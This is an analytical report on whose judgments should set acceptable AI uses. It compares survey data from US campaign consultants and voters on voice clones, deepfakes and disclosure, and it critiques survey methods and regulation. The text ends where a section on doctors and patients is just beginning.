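# Whose judgments should set acceptable AI uses when practitioners and publics disagree

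## Who sets the rules for using AI, and what it means for two groups to disagree

A usage norm is a rule, formal or informal, about what people may use artificial intelligence (AI) for. These rules appear in laws, professional codes, AI companies' terms for customers, and office handbooks. People who use AI in their work often judge a use differently from the people it affects, which raises the question of whose judgment the rules should follow. American election campaigns are the best-measured case of this disagreement.

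A candidate gives a newspaper a written statement. The campaign later wants to use it in an advert, but nobody recorded the candidate saying it. With the candidate's permission, the campaign feeds old speeches into a voice-cloning tool, has the clone read the statement word for word, and labels the advert as containing an AI voice. The result is synthetic media, meaning images, audio or video that AI has made or altered. The label is a form of disclosure because it tells the audience that the campaign used AI.

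Campaign professionals are divided over adverts of this kind. In a survey of 213 members of the American Association of Political Consultants, 48% called a very similar case ethical and 40% called it unethical (AAPC, *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting*, 2026). Voters seem far less accepting. In Greenwood's *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics* (2026), 80% of likely voters thought it unacceptable for a campaign to generate a voice like its own candidate's, even with disclosure.

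In December 2023, the party of Imran Khan, Pakistan's jailed former prime minister, broadcast a speech in an AI clone of his voice. DW's *Pakistani ex-PM Imran Khan uses AI 'voice clone' from jail* (2023) reports that Khan sent out a shorthand script, lawyers expanded it, and the party labeled the audio as an AI voice based on his notes. The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us* describes a case in the United States, where Bobby Rush of Illinois delivered an endorsement in an AI-enhanced voice because cancer had weakened his vocal cords.

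The technique looks worse when a campaign uses it against an opponent. In October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) made a video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer speaking a line he had given only to a print reporter. The video was a deepfake, which is synthetic media that realistically shows a person doing or saying something they did not. In NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025), the committee defended the video by saying that the words were Schumer's own. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at Berkeley, replied that the committee could have printed the quotation over a photograph. Farid has a point, because the video added things that were not in the quotation. According to Associated Press' *GOP turns Schumer print quotes into AI-generated video* (2025), it ended on an AI-generated close-up of Schumer with a wide grin.

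A candidate who agrees to the cloning can approve the tone as well as the words, so the complaint about a stolen likeness no longer applies. Listeners can still object that the advert lets them hear a moment that never took place, and that they may miss the label.

Practitioners are people who use AI in professional work, here the consultants who make the advert. The general public is all adults or all voters, whether or not a given use of AI affects them. Affected people are those whom a particular use directly affects, here the voters whom the advert targets and, in the Schumer case, Schumer himself. Most people who answer a national poll about campaign adverts will never see the advert, so a poll of the general public can be a poor guide to what the affected people think.

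One person can belong to all three groups. A consultant who lives in Maryland and clones voices for a living is also a Maryland voter and gets the same election adverts as the neighbours. The general public also includes many people who use AI. In the poll that Greenwood describes, 61% of voters used AI tools at least a few times a month. The groups differ in the position from which a person judges a use, and someone who holds several positions may give a different answer in each.

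### Where usage norms come from

The general public has its most formal say through law, since voters elect the legislators. By June 2026, 31 American states had laws on election deepfakes, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported in Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Twenty-eight require disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit certain deepfakes even with a label. The cloned-voice advert would probably be legal under either approach. Louisiana requires a clear warning on adverts that falsely depict state and local candidates, and the campaign has supplied one. Maryland bans deepfakes used to produce materially false information, a description that is hard to apply to a statement the candidate really made. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* notes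 that many other states' laws apply only to media intended to harm a candidate, and a campaign does not intend to harm its own candidate.

Some states give permission legal weight of its own. According to the law firm Wiley's guide *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, states such as Montana and Virginia give people something like a property right in their likeness and voice, so they can sue over an imitation made without their consent. Such a right protects Schumer but doesn't help a voter who dislikes hearing a clone.

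Legislators, advocacy groups and judges all influence the law. In July 2023, Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission to ban AI misrepresentations of candidates in campaign adverts. The commission declined, and *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey* defends that decision. Judges can strike down laws even when the public supports them. WBUR (2026) reported that a court struck down a California law on political deepfakes in August 2025 on First Amendment grounds.

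Professional codes are a form of self-regulation, in which practitioners write the rules and their profession enforces them on its members. AAPC's *Policy Statement on Generative AI* (2023), an early code from the consultants' association, bans deepfakes, even those with a disclaimer. It defines a deepfake by its purpose, as realistic synthetic content "intended to lead voters to deceptive conclusions" about a candidate, party or issue. A consultant could argue that the cloned-voice advert is not a deepfake because it leads voters to a true conclusion about what the candidate thinks, while a critic could reply that it leads them to a false one about what the candidate said aloud. The code does not resolve this disagreement, and it binds only the association's members.

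AI companies publish usage policies that set out what customers may do with their models. Neither consultants nor voters have a vote on these policies, though a company may choose to listen to them. The policies can take effect faster than any law. During the 2024 presidential campaign, OpenAI suspended chatbots that imitated two of the candidates, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., according to the Social Science Research Council. Kennedy's chatbot came back after the campaign switched to another provider, which shows the limits of one company's policy. Social media platforms also have their own labelling rules for political adverts.

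Employers' rules are the least visible of the four. Managers write them, often for reasons that have little to do with ethics. The Democratic National Committee's new policy allows staff to use Google's Gemini because it fits well with the committee's existing tools, an official told Axios (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026). Many campaign operations, particularly small ones, lack clear policies in several areas, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*. Clients can apply some pressure, since 56% of the consultants AAPC surveyed had received client questions about AI in the past year, but the voters who receive the adverts have no comparable way to do so.

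### Three ways to disagree

An acceptability judgment is a person's answer when asked whether a described use of AI is acceptable or ethical. Two groups whose judgments differ may disagree about where acceptable use ends, which uses are worse than others, or who should decide. People often confuse these disagreements, which need different remedies.

Suppose two groups each rank the possible uses of AI in a campaign from most to least acceptable, then mark the point below which nothing is allowed. If their rankings are identical but their marks are in different places, they disagree only about the uses between the two marks.

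The consultants come close to this pattern. AAPC asked its members about six uses, ranging from small edits to an advert to fictional voter testimonials with no disclosure. On average, members who use AI every day and members who use it less often put the six in the same order, though individual members may not share it. The two groups split over the disclosed clone of a printed quotation, with daily users on average in favour and the others against. Part of the order is uncertain, because there were only about 90 less frequent users and they rated two of the worst uses almost equally badly. Still, a dispute like this is fairly tractable, because the two sides have the same sense of what makes a use bad and differ over how much of it to tolerate.

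A disagreement over how to rank uses goes deeper, because moving a single line will not satisfy both sides. Campaigns & Elections' *Consultants Reckon With the Rise of the 'Deep-Not-So-Fake'* describes a panel of Democratic consultants at which Nicolas Magalhaes objected to the Schumer video because Schumer had not given permission, while Megan Sullivan objected that its label was too slight to count. Both objections apply to the Schumer video, but they lead to opposite rankings of two other possible adverts. One clones a willing candidate without any label, and the other clones an unwilling opponent under a large, unmissable label. Someone who cares most about permission will think the second advert is worse, while someone who cares most about disclosure will think the first is.

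People can also agree on the uses and disagree about who should decide. Democratic and Republican consultants put AAPC's six uses in the same order too, but 59% of the Democrats wanted government to lead in setting standards, against 31% of the Republicans, most of whom preferred self-regulation. Conversely, two people may both want the legislature to decide but hope it passes opposite laws.

### How surveys measure acceptability, and what distorts the answers

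Researchers usually describe a use, ask people to rate it, and summarize the answers as a net rating, which is the share approving minus the share disapproving, in percentage points. For the disclosed clone of a printed quotation, 48% of consultants called the use ethical and 40% called it unethical, so the net rating is +8.

The net rating leaves out the remaining 12%, who answered "it depends" or "don't know". It could have ranged from −4, if all of them had opposed the advert, to +20, if all of them had supported it. "It depends" may even be the most careful answer, since AAPC's question did not specify whether the candidate had agreed to the recording. Grouping it with "don't know" treats people who gave a considered, conditional answer as if they had no view.

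The wording of the question also affects the answer. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) advises pollsters to ask about one concept at a time, because people read broad terms differently. The comparison between consultants and voters at the start of this section does not meet that standard. The consultants judged audio of "a candidate" reading a quotation that had really appeared in print. The voters, as Greenwood reports the question, judged a voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate, with no mention of a genuine quotation. Some of them may have imagined the cloned voice saying something new. The gap between 40% and 80% therefore reflects differences between both the groups and the questions, and there is no way to tell how much each contributes.

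The two groups also answered in different moral terms. Consultants chose between "ethical" and "unethical", while the voters' figures are for "unacceptable". A person can disapprove of an act and still think it is allowed. In *It's not right but it's permitted*, Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017) tested with 660 participants whether researchers can treat words such as "blame", "wrongness" and "permissibility" as synonyms. They concluded that the differences are subtle but relevant. They also found that changing an act's legal status shifted people's judgments under every term, most of all when the question was about impermissibility. Neither "ethical" nor "acceptable" is among the terms named here, so the size of the effect on AI polls is unknown, but it is unlikely to explain a 40-point gap by itself.

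"Acceptance" is also ambiguous. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that researchers used perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust interchangeably. It defines acceptance as willingness to use AI. A voter who asks a chatbot for recipes every evening has accepted AI in that sense, but may still find the cloned voice unacceptable.

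Answers to questions about disclosure are especially easy to misread, because most people can want a use of AI to be disclosed and still object to it. In Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), 73.7% of respondents said that campaigns should always have to disclose their use of AI in campaign messages. But in the poll that Greenwood describes, disclosure reduced the share of people objecting to a cloned voice only from 84% to 80%.

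Surveys also differ in how they recruit respondents. The *Artificial Intelligence* survey from the Annenberg Public Policy Center uses a probability-based panel, which invites people at random. Surveys of professionals seldom do this. AAPC sent its members emails and text messages, and 213 completed the questionnaire. The association reports a margin of error of 6.7 points, the textbook figure for a random sample of that size (1.96 × √(0.25/213) ≈ 0.067). The formula assumes that chance alone decided who took part. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes AAPOR's view that giving such a margin for an opt-in or self-identified sample "is misleading". Much the same concern applies to the AAPC survey because each member chose whether to reply, even though members did not volunteer for a panel.

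Daily AI users, who made up 57% of the sample, gave the disclosed clone a net rating of +24, while less frequent users gave it −13. If people who like AI were more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it, daily users' true share of the membership is lower than 57%. At 35%, the overall rating would fall to zero. Comparisons with the previous year's survey (AAPC Foundation, 2025) have a related weakness, because 61 of its 200 respondents were lapsed members. A small change in results between the two years may therefore reflect a change in who answered.

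Sponsors choose the poll questions, and some have a stake in the result. FIRE, a free-speech group, led *Americans worry about AI in politics* with the finding that 45% of registered voters were extremely or very concerned that officials could abuse rules on election-related AI to suppress criticism. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, reported in *New Polling* (2026) that 55% of voters in battleground Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks, while 19% were more excited about its potential growth. Both findings may well be accurate, since voters can fear both AI and censorship, but each sponsor asked about the fear that suited its case. The consultants' own foundation also had a stake in the voter poll it sponsored on cloned voices, but the results were bad for consultants, so it is harder to suspect that the sponsor's interests shaped them.

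### From a gap to a rule

Suppose a survey fixed all of these problems, asking good samples of consultants and voters the same question in the same words, and the voters still objected twice as often. That would establish that the groups differ, but not whether either group is right about the cloned voice or should write the rule. Biały and colleagues warn against "conflating normative aspirations with empirical findings", and the temptation is strong here because a large majority is easily mistaken for proof that the majority is right.

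Basing a rule on the disagreement between consultants and voters requires a further premise, which has to be argued for. That premise might be about who judges better. Perhaps consultants understand how a label affects an audience, or perhaps voters know best what misleads them. It might instead be about who is entitled to decide, which is a separate question, since a doctor can be right about the best treatment without having the right to impose it on a patient who refuses, and a legislature can have every right to pass a law that is mistaken.

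When AAPC asked its members who should decide, 49% favoured some form of self-regulation and 44% favoured government. Such a survey can't settle the question, because people disagree about whether consultants' preferences should carry any weight.

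## What campaign consultants and voters each accept

AAPC surveyed its members in spring 2025 and again in March 2026. Over that time, the share using AI at least once a day rose from 34% to 57%. Both times, AAPC described hypothetical campaign uses of AI and asked whether each was ethical, unethical or dependent on the context.

Members hardly disagree about AI that stays in the background. In 2026, 87% thought it ethical to test and optimize digital adverts with machine learning, and 80% thought the same of small edits to an advert, such as adding an American flag. (AAPC's 2026 summary table has these two figures the other way round. But the breakdown by frequency of use in the same report averages out to 87% for testing and 80% for edits, and the 2025 report also puts testing ahead, so the summary table is probably wrong.)

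Members' opinions change when AI makes a person appear to speak. 48% accept using a cloned voice to read a candidate's printed quotation if the use of AI is disclosed, and 14% accept it if it is not. Fewer approve of fictional voter testimonials, in which a campaign presents AI-generated text and faces as "typical supporters". 21% of members call these ethical when the advert discloses the use of AI, and 5% when it does not.

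The 2025 survey covered some uses that AAPC later dropped. One was an advert made entirely by AI, including the visuals and audio. AAPC found that 58% of members considered this ethical with disclosure and 14% without. FiftyPlusOne reports that 68% of Republican consultants approved of the disclosed version, compared with 56% of Democrats and 41% of nonpartisans. Even with disclosure, only 20% of members accepted edits that change what a scene means, such as removing protest signs or inserting a crowd to make an event look well attended. Consultants therefore seem to care less about how much AI an advert uses than about what it leads people to believe.

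Opinions shifted little over the year. Approval of the disclosed voice clone rose from 42% to 48% and disapproval fell from 46% to 40%, but chance alone could produce changes of six points in samples of about 200. Growth in daily use may also explain some of the rise, since daily users are more accepting.

Frequent and infrequent AI users differ most on how much disclosure reduces their objections. Disclosure lowers disapproval of the fictional testimonials from 88% to 59% among daily users, but only from 93% to 83% among members who use AI less often. Party matters less. Three quarters of Democrats object to the disclosed testimonials, compared with 63% of Republicans, and some of that difference may reflect frequency of use, because 64% of Republican members use AI daily, compared with 49% of Democrats.

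67% of AAPC members want more regulation of campaign AI, including 25% who want much stricter rules and 42% who want some additional ones. Support is higher among Democrats (82%) than Republicans (53%). Only 44% of members want government to take the lead in setting standards, so at least 23% want more government regulation but either prefer that someone else lead or have no view on who should. A consultant can consistently want the legislature to outlaw malicious deepfakes and the profession to work out everything else. Several written comments in AAPC's report fit that description, with members supporting penalties for deepfakes meant to fool people but not for parody or ordinary business use.

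Among all members, 33% would leave standards to industry organizations such as AAPC, 12% to individual campaigns and consultants, and 4% to the technology companies. Together they make up the 49% who prefer self-regulation. Support for self-regulation among Democrats rose from 28% to 40% in a year.

### The cloned voice, with and without a label

In October 2026 the AAPC Foundation asked 1,568 likely voters about three uses of AI, each with and without disclosure. Greenwood reports that 95% of them found it unacceptable for a campaign to make a video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said, and 93% still did when the campaign disclosed the use of AI. Disclosure changed their views only slightly more for the other two uses, which were cloning the voice of the campaign's own candidate and writing fundraising emails and texts.

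The table sets the voters' answers beside the consultants'. "Disapprove" means "unethical" for consultants and "unacceptable" for voters.

| Use of AI | Who judged it | Disapprove, no disclosure | Disapprove, with disclosure | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advert made wholly by AI | Consultants, 2025 | 55% | 17% | 38 |
| Cloned reading of a candidate's printed quotation | Consultants, 2026 | 76% | 40% | 36 |
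| Edits that change the context of a scene | Consultants, 2025 | 90% | 63% | 27 |
| Fictional voter testimonials | Consultants, 2026 | 91% | 69% | 22 |
| Fundraising emails and texts | Voters, 2026 | 51% | 46% | 5 |
| Voice like the campaign's own candidate | Voters, 2026 | 84% | 80% | 4 |
| Video of an opponent saying invented words | Voters, 2026 | 95% | 93% | 2 |

Without disclosure, 76% of consultants and 84% of voters disapprove of the cloned voice. Disclosure cuts disapproval to 40% among consultants but only to 80% among voters.

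The questions differed, though, since only the consultants knew that the candidate had really said the words. If the quotation is real, only the recording is false, and a label corrects that. Listeners who don't know whether the quotation is real would still have to guess whether the candidate ever held the opinion, even with a label disclosing that the voice is synthetic. This probably explains some of the difference between the 36-point fall and the 4-point fall.

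The rest of the table suggests that the wording does not explain all of the difference. Consultants' disapproval falls by at least 22 points for every use, including the testimonials, where both the words and the speakers are fake. Voters' disapproval never falls by more than 5 points, even for fundraising messages, where it could have fallen much further. The consultants' survey may exaggerate the difference if each member rated the disclosed and undisclosed versions side by side, because the pairing would have hinted that the label was what mattered. AAPC does not say whether members did so.

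Consultants have a professional reason to think that a label makes an AI clone acceptable, since political adverts have used actors and staged scenes for decades. One Republican member told AAPC that "AI dramatizations are ethically no different than actors". Many voters evidently disagree, and their objection extends beyond politics. Gallup found that 62% of Americans think it unacceptable for businesses to use AI to create people or voices for adverts, even with clear disclosure, although 75% accept AI as an aid to brainstorming and early drafts.

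### How often campaigns disclose

Voters want disclosure even though it does little to make them accept the uses themselves. In a May 2026 poll of 1,010 likely voters by the Rainey Center, a think tank, 57% said disclosure of AI-generated content was very important to them, and 78% said it was at least somewhat important. In the Verasight poll of the same month, 73.7% wanted campaigns always to disclose AI in their messages, 9.9% wanted disclosure when a message contains images, video or audio, and 8.0% wanted it when a message is misleading. Only 3.5% would require no disclosure.

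Campaigns fall well short of this. Anchor Change, a newsletter on technology and politics, published the Rainey Center's figures beside its own survey of 68 campaign professionals. Of those who use AI for content that voters see, 12% always disclose it, while 31% either don't disclose it or haven't decided. A third of all respondents have no AI policy. Twelve percent of 68 people is about eight, and the real number is smaller if some respondents produce nothing for voters. Routine disclosure is uncommon among the people who answered, but the sample is too small to give a reliable rate for the industry.

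The professionals may also have been thinking of innocent uses. They most commonly used AI for research (65%), news monitoring (64%) and drafting (59%). Anchor Change argues that a chatbot talking to a voter should identify itself and that an AI-generated image in an advert should carry a label, but that an email that a person wrote and AI tightened probably needs neither. Most voters would apparently go further. Verasight asked about AI that campaigns use to "write, edit, or generate" messages, and nearly three quarters of respondents still chose "always". A disclosure rule based on that answer would require a label on almost every email a modern campaign sends.

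During the 2026 midterms, the National Republican Congressional Committee paid for an advert in western North Carolina that appears to use AI to show the Democratic candidate, Jamie Ager, hosting a "drag queen barn dance". The campaign of his opponent, Jennifer Balkcom, authorized it. *AI, Political Attack Ads, and the Erosion of Trust* (Bitzer, 2026) reports that the apparent basis was a 2019 costume festival on a farm that Ager owns. Like the Schumer video, the advert started from something real and added a scene that nobody had filmed.

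*43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026) reports an October poll by Scripps News and Talker Research. The figure is hard to interpret because people who are still fooled can't report it, and some who think an advert fooled them may be blaming AI for ordinary spin. But it suggests that voters think of deception by AI as something that happens to them, and not only as a hypothetical in a questionnaire.

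### Whether disapproval costs a campaign anything

Julie Sweet, AAPC's director of advocacy and industry relations, told Greenwood that for consultants "the goal still remains to get to 50 percent plus one". Sweet judges AI by whether it helps a campaign get there. If consultants judge it that way, voters' disapproval will restrain them mainly when it loses a campaign votes.

In the Verasight poll, 44.7% of voters said they would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign used AI to write materials such as websites, adverts and canvassing scripts. Only 11.0% said they would be more likely to, and 44.3% said it would make no difference. These answers may overstate how much drafting a canvassing script with a chatbot would hurt a campaign, because it is much easier to tell a pollster that you would punish a candidate than to vote for the other party.

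In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2026), Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke tested how voters react when they learn how campaigns use AI. They ran three preregistered studies in 2024 with more than 7,600 Americans, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting the data. They sort campaign AI into operations, outreach and deception. Operations covers internal work, such as transcribing meetings or planning which doors volunteers should knock on. Outreach means finding persuadable voters and tailoring messages to them. Deception includes deepfakes, robocalls in which a machine poses as a person, and astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

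In their explanation, people object to a use when they think it violates a norm, meaning a shared expectation about how campaigns should behave. In the first study, 1,199 members of an online panel from the polling company Ipsos each rated nine uses from a list of fifteen. Depending on the use, 64% to 70% saw a norm violation in the deceptive uses, 55% to 59% in the outreach uses, and 48% to 64% in the uses for operations.

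In the second study, Jungherr and colleagues randomly assigned 1,985 people to read about deceptive, operational or outreach uses of AI, or to a control group. Those who read about deception were more worried than the other groups and more likely to see a norm violation. But they did not rate the parties significantly less favourably or think elections significantly less fair.

The third study tested for a penalty more directly. Its 4,451 participants were Democrats, Republicans and independents in roughly equal numbers. Some read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates, others read about such uses by Republican candidates, and a control group read nothing. Democrats and Republicans who read about their own side's conduct recognized it as a norm violation but still rated their party as highly as the control group did. Ratings among opponents and independents did not change significantly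 either. A study can fail to find an effect because it is too weak to detect one, so the researchers also ran equivalence tests, which check whether any effect must be small. These tests also pointed to no substantial shift in any group.

Jungherr and colleagues attribute the missing penalty largely to partisan loyalty and motivated reasoning, the habit of making excuses for one's own side. This explains the reaction of a party's supporters, but it works less well for opponents and independents, who have no reason to make excuses and whom the researchers had expected to react more strongly. Opponents may have had little goodwill left to lose. Independents are harder to explain, but perhaps they assume that both parties do this sort of thing, or don't hold a whole party responsible for what a few candidates do.

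If it is the latter, the result is incomplete. The experiments measured how people feel about parties, and a voter could think no worse of the Republican Party but still abandon the Republican candidate who ran the deepfake. Participants also read short descriptions, whereas real voters might see the advert itself, followed by a week of news coverage. A shift too small to matter in an experiment can still decide a close race.

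Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to consider being contacted about a political issue they cared about. The contact came from either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and its stated purpose was either to inform or to persuade. In both countries, people found contact from a chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy, and they trusted the organization behind it less, even though the descriptions stated that the campaigner was a chatbot.

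These results can tentatively be reconciled with the absence of a party penalty. Most Americans have held opinions of the two main parties for years, and one more story about campaign tactics does little to change them. People have no such opinion of an unfamiliar organization, so its use of a chatbot may considerably affect what they think of it. If so, voters' disapproval would be a greater risk for a local campaign or a new advocacy group than for a national party committee, the kind of body that paid for the Schumer and Ager adverts.

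For the big committees, at least, public disapproval may not be a deterrent. A campaign considering a deepfake will weigh the votes it could win against the votes it could lose. The expected loss is small if the party's standing barely moves, and smaller still if many viewers never realize the video is fake. A campaign that labels its adverts may even do worse than one that doesn't, since an AAPC Foundation experiment found that disclaimers can cause mistrust, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*.

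One Democratic consultant who uses AI several times a day told AAPC that without real penalties for deepfakes, "whichever side is the most ruthless in making stuff up" would gain an unfair advantage. A consultant who thinks deepfakes are wrong may still feel pressure to make them if the other side does. This may partly explain why consultants want more laws even though they strongly favor self-regulation.

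Consultants worry about how voters will react to AI, but inaccurate output concerns them more. Of Anchor Change's 68 respondents, 60% were very or somewhat concerned that voters would react badly to AI. When asked to name their top concerns, 75% chose inaccurate output, which ranked first, while only 27% chose voter backlash, which ranked second to last.

### What voters want from regulation

Deceptive campaigning may harm other people even if it doesn't harm the campaigns responsible. In the second of their three 2024 studies, Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether governments should temporarily halt all development and use of powerful AI. In the control group, 29% agreed, compared with 38% of people who had just read about deceptive campaigning. Those readers also gave more support to strict oversight of AI in elections and to putting safety ahead of innovation. In the study of partisans,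 Democrats became more supportive of a halt whichever party was accused of deception.

Jungherr and colleagues regard this as a harm that campaigns do to everyone else who develops or uses AI, and they worry about blunt rules that slow useful work without reducing the danger. That judgment depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is, and a reader who favours a halt for other reasons would be unlikely to see nine more points of support as a harm. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts, because the researchers measured it right after people read about the deception. They also warn against assuming that legislators will respond, citing gun control, where strong public concern has coexisted with inaction.

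Synthetic campaign material may also harm elections by lowering confidence in their results. Christoffersen (2026), in *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed about 1,000 American adults during the 2024 election and a similar number after it. In both surveys, people who thought they had often seen such material had less confidence in election results. The surveys cannot show whether the perceived exposure or the lower confidence came first. People who already distrust elections may be quicker to suspect that a video is fake. The experiment in which reading about AI deception did not change perceptions of electoral fairness gives some support to this explanation.

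VOP's *Common Ground 2026* (2026), a series of surveys in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, found that large majorities of Democrats and Republicans favour requiring labels on deepfakes and banning political campaigns from using them. AAPC's own code also bans deepfakes, but it counts something as a deepfake only if its maker intends it to deceive, so its ban could allow a labelled clone of a willing candidate. Since 80% of voters oppose a labelled clone, many may want a ban that covers it.

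Self-interest does not fully explain why people want rules for campaign AI. *Explaining public preferences for regulating Artificial Intelligence in election campaigns* (Rauchfleisch, Jungherr and Wuttke, 2025) compared 1,199 Americans with 1,200 people in Taiwan, where a presidential election had just taken place. Average support for regulating campaign AI was 5.09 on a seven-point scale in the United States and 4.60 in Taiwan. In both countries, people thought campaigns influence other voters more than themselves, a pattern psychologists call third-person perception.

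The two countries differed in how this perception related to support for rules. Among Americans, each extra point of presumed influence on other people went with 0.31 points more support for regulation, while each extra point for influence on oneself went with 0.08 points less. So the Americans who most supported regulation tended to think campaigns swayed other people but not them. In Taiwan, support was highest among people who thought campaigns swayed everyone, themselves included. Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest that Americans associate misuse of AI with the opposing party, whereas people in Taiwan see a common threat, in part because they fear disinformation from China. The surveys can't confirm this, but it would fit the finding that both Democrats and Republicans supported regulation more than Americans with no party did.

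Many Americans who want protection from AI in campaigns seem to want it for voters they consider more gullible than themselves. They may be right about those voters, but they are not describing their own experience. A poll of voters therefore may not record the judgment of the people an advert affects.

A candidate in Taiwan also chose to use an AI version of his own voice. In 2023 Ko Wen-je, the presidential candidate of the Taiwan People's Party, released a campaign song in the cloned voice, then released the voice model so that supporters could make things with it. The party's supporters were neither more nor less favourable to regulation than people with no party, so a popular example from their own side had apparently not persuaded them that rules were unnecessary.

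Rauchfleisch and colleagues had also planned to count agreement with a statement favouring voluntary ethical commitments as opposition to regulation. In the American data, the statement fitted so poorly with the other questions that they dropped it. People often misread reversed questions, which may explain part of the poor fit. But it may also mean that voters, like many consultants, don't see self-regulation and law as alternatives.

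### Where the two groups agree and where they part

Consultants and voters both think fabrication is the worst thing a campaign can do with AI. Consultants gave their lowest rating to undisclosed testimonials from supporters who don't exist. In the 2024 survey by Jungherr and colleagues, the public worried most about a similar use out of the fifteen listed, fake social media posts that seem to come from a candidate's supporters, which worried 76% of those who rated it. Misleading deepfakes are also the consultants' top concern about AI in campaigns, and 63% of AAPC's members placed them in their top three.

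The two groups also agree that AI does the least harm in back-office work. Sweet drew this conclusion from the voter survey, and the public's least negative ratings in 2024 were for planning volunteers' routes and transcribing meetings. Even for route planning, though, 48% of respondents agreed that campaigns should not act this way. That figure is probably too high, because some people agree with almost any survey statement, but it is still hard to read as approval.

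Consultants are far more accepting than voters of AI in everyday work such as writing fundraising messages. In 2025, 69% of consultants thought it ethical to have AI draft fundraising emails that mimic a candidate's tone and personal voice, and no more than 19% thought it unethical. About half of voters object to AI-written fundraising messages. In this case, the difference in question wording makes the gap more convincing, because the consultants' question explicitly included mimicry and was therefore the more provocative of the two.

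On these figures, the gap is wider for message testing than for the disclosed voice clone. Among consultants, 87% think it ethical to use AI to find out which adverts persuade people best, and only 4% think it unethical. Among the public, 55% thought that using AI to try out messages on simulated focus groups violated a norm, and 58% thought the same of using it to tailor adverts to individuals. The size of the gap is uncertain because the surveys are two years apart and their questions differ.

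Greater familiarity with AI may not bring the views of consultants and voters closer together. Consultants who use AI daily are more tolerant than their colleagues, but Christoffersen found that members of the public who were more familiar with technology were less tolerant of synthetic campaign material. People who distrusted the professional news media were more tolerant of such material.

Voters may also know little about the uses they and consultants disagree about most. Jungherr and colleagues analysed 3,333 news articles about AI in American elections and found that 64% discussed deception, while only 9% discussed how campaigns might use AI in their operations or to reach voters.

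## How professionals and the public differ in medicine, news and AI research

Views on AI in campaigning may be a poor guide to views on AI in other kinds of work. Many people who see a political advert want the candidate to lose, so they have reason to distrust anything that makes the advert more persuasive. Patients want their treatment to succeed, and readers want the news to be accurate. If voters object to campaign AI mainly because they distrust politicians, professionals and the public should agree more closely in medicine and journalism than they do in campaigning.

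Few surveys put the same questions to professionals and the public, and those that do seldom measure whether people find a use of AI acceptable. They usually measure whether people feel comfortable with AI, trust it or expect it to do good. A doctor can expect great benefits from AI and still think it wrong to use it on patients without telling them.

### Doctors and patients

The closest match in medicine comes from Saasouh, Ghanem and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of patient and physician sentiment on artificial intelligence use*. Early in 2024 they asked three questions of 382 Americans who said they were physicians and 760 who worked outside healthcare, whom they call patients. They found no significant overall difference between the groups on any question.

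In one question, physicians and patients rated on a seven-point scale how comfortable they were with relying on AI to support medical decisions. About 10% or less of each group chose any given level of discomfort. Physicians most often answered "extremely comfortable" and patients "quite comfortable", though physicians were also more likely than patients to be neutral.

Both groups also said how far they trusted AI, compared with physicians, to choose treatments. About 30% of each group preferred the two working together, and a similar share of patients favoured AI within limits. Both groups' answers about how AI would affect the doctor-patient relationship varied widely, but leaned slightly towards a stronger relationship.

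Physicians were more likely than patients to trust AI over physicians, but also more likely to trust physicians over AI. The overall result on trust does not show this difference. Saasouh and colleagues used a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks everyone's answers together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. If physicians cluster at both ends and patients in the middle, the high and low ranks cancel out and the test detects no difference. Physicians may therefore be more divided about AI than patients are, even if the two groups are similar on average.

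A more serious problem is that many of the survey's self-described physicians may not have been physicians. The researchers recruited random internet users, yet a third of the 1,142 people they analysed said they were physicians, who make up well under 1% of American adults. The researchers describe no step that would have steered the survey towards doctors, and they acknowledge that they could not verify anyone's identity. Seventeen of the "physicians" gave their specialty as orthodontics, which is a branch of dentistry. If many of the others were ordinary internet users too, it is no surprise that the two groups agreed. Saasouh also founded a company that co-owns the survey platform, which makes this in effect a vendor survey.

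Separate surveys of doctors and the public have better samples but use different questions. The American Medical Association, the main American doctors' association, questioned 1,692 physicians in January and February for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). The survey's summary says that over 80% use AI professionally, but that figure includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers, while 72% reported at least one use.

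Doctors use AI more for paperwork than for diagnosis. In the association's survey, 30% used it to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes. Only 17% used it to help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

Doctors have also become more positive about AI, while the public seems to have become less open to it. The share of physicians who see at least some advantage in using it for patient care rose from 69% in 2024 to 76% in 2026. Over the same period, the share of Americans open to AI in their own care fell from 52% to 42%, according to an Ohio State University medical center poll reported in the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026). The poll had 1,007 respondents and a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to HealthDay's *Americans may be losing trust for AI in health care* (2026), so chance is unlikely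 to explain a ten-point fall. The two trends are not strictly comparable, because a patient can see advantages in AI and still prefer care without it.

### Being told, and having a say

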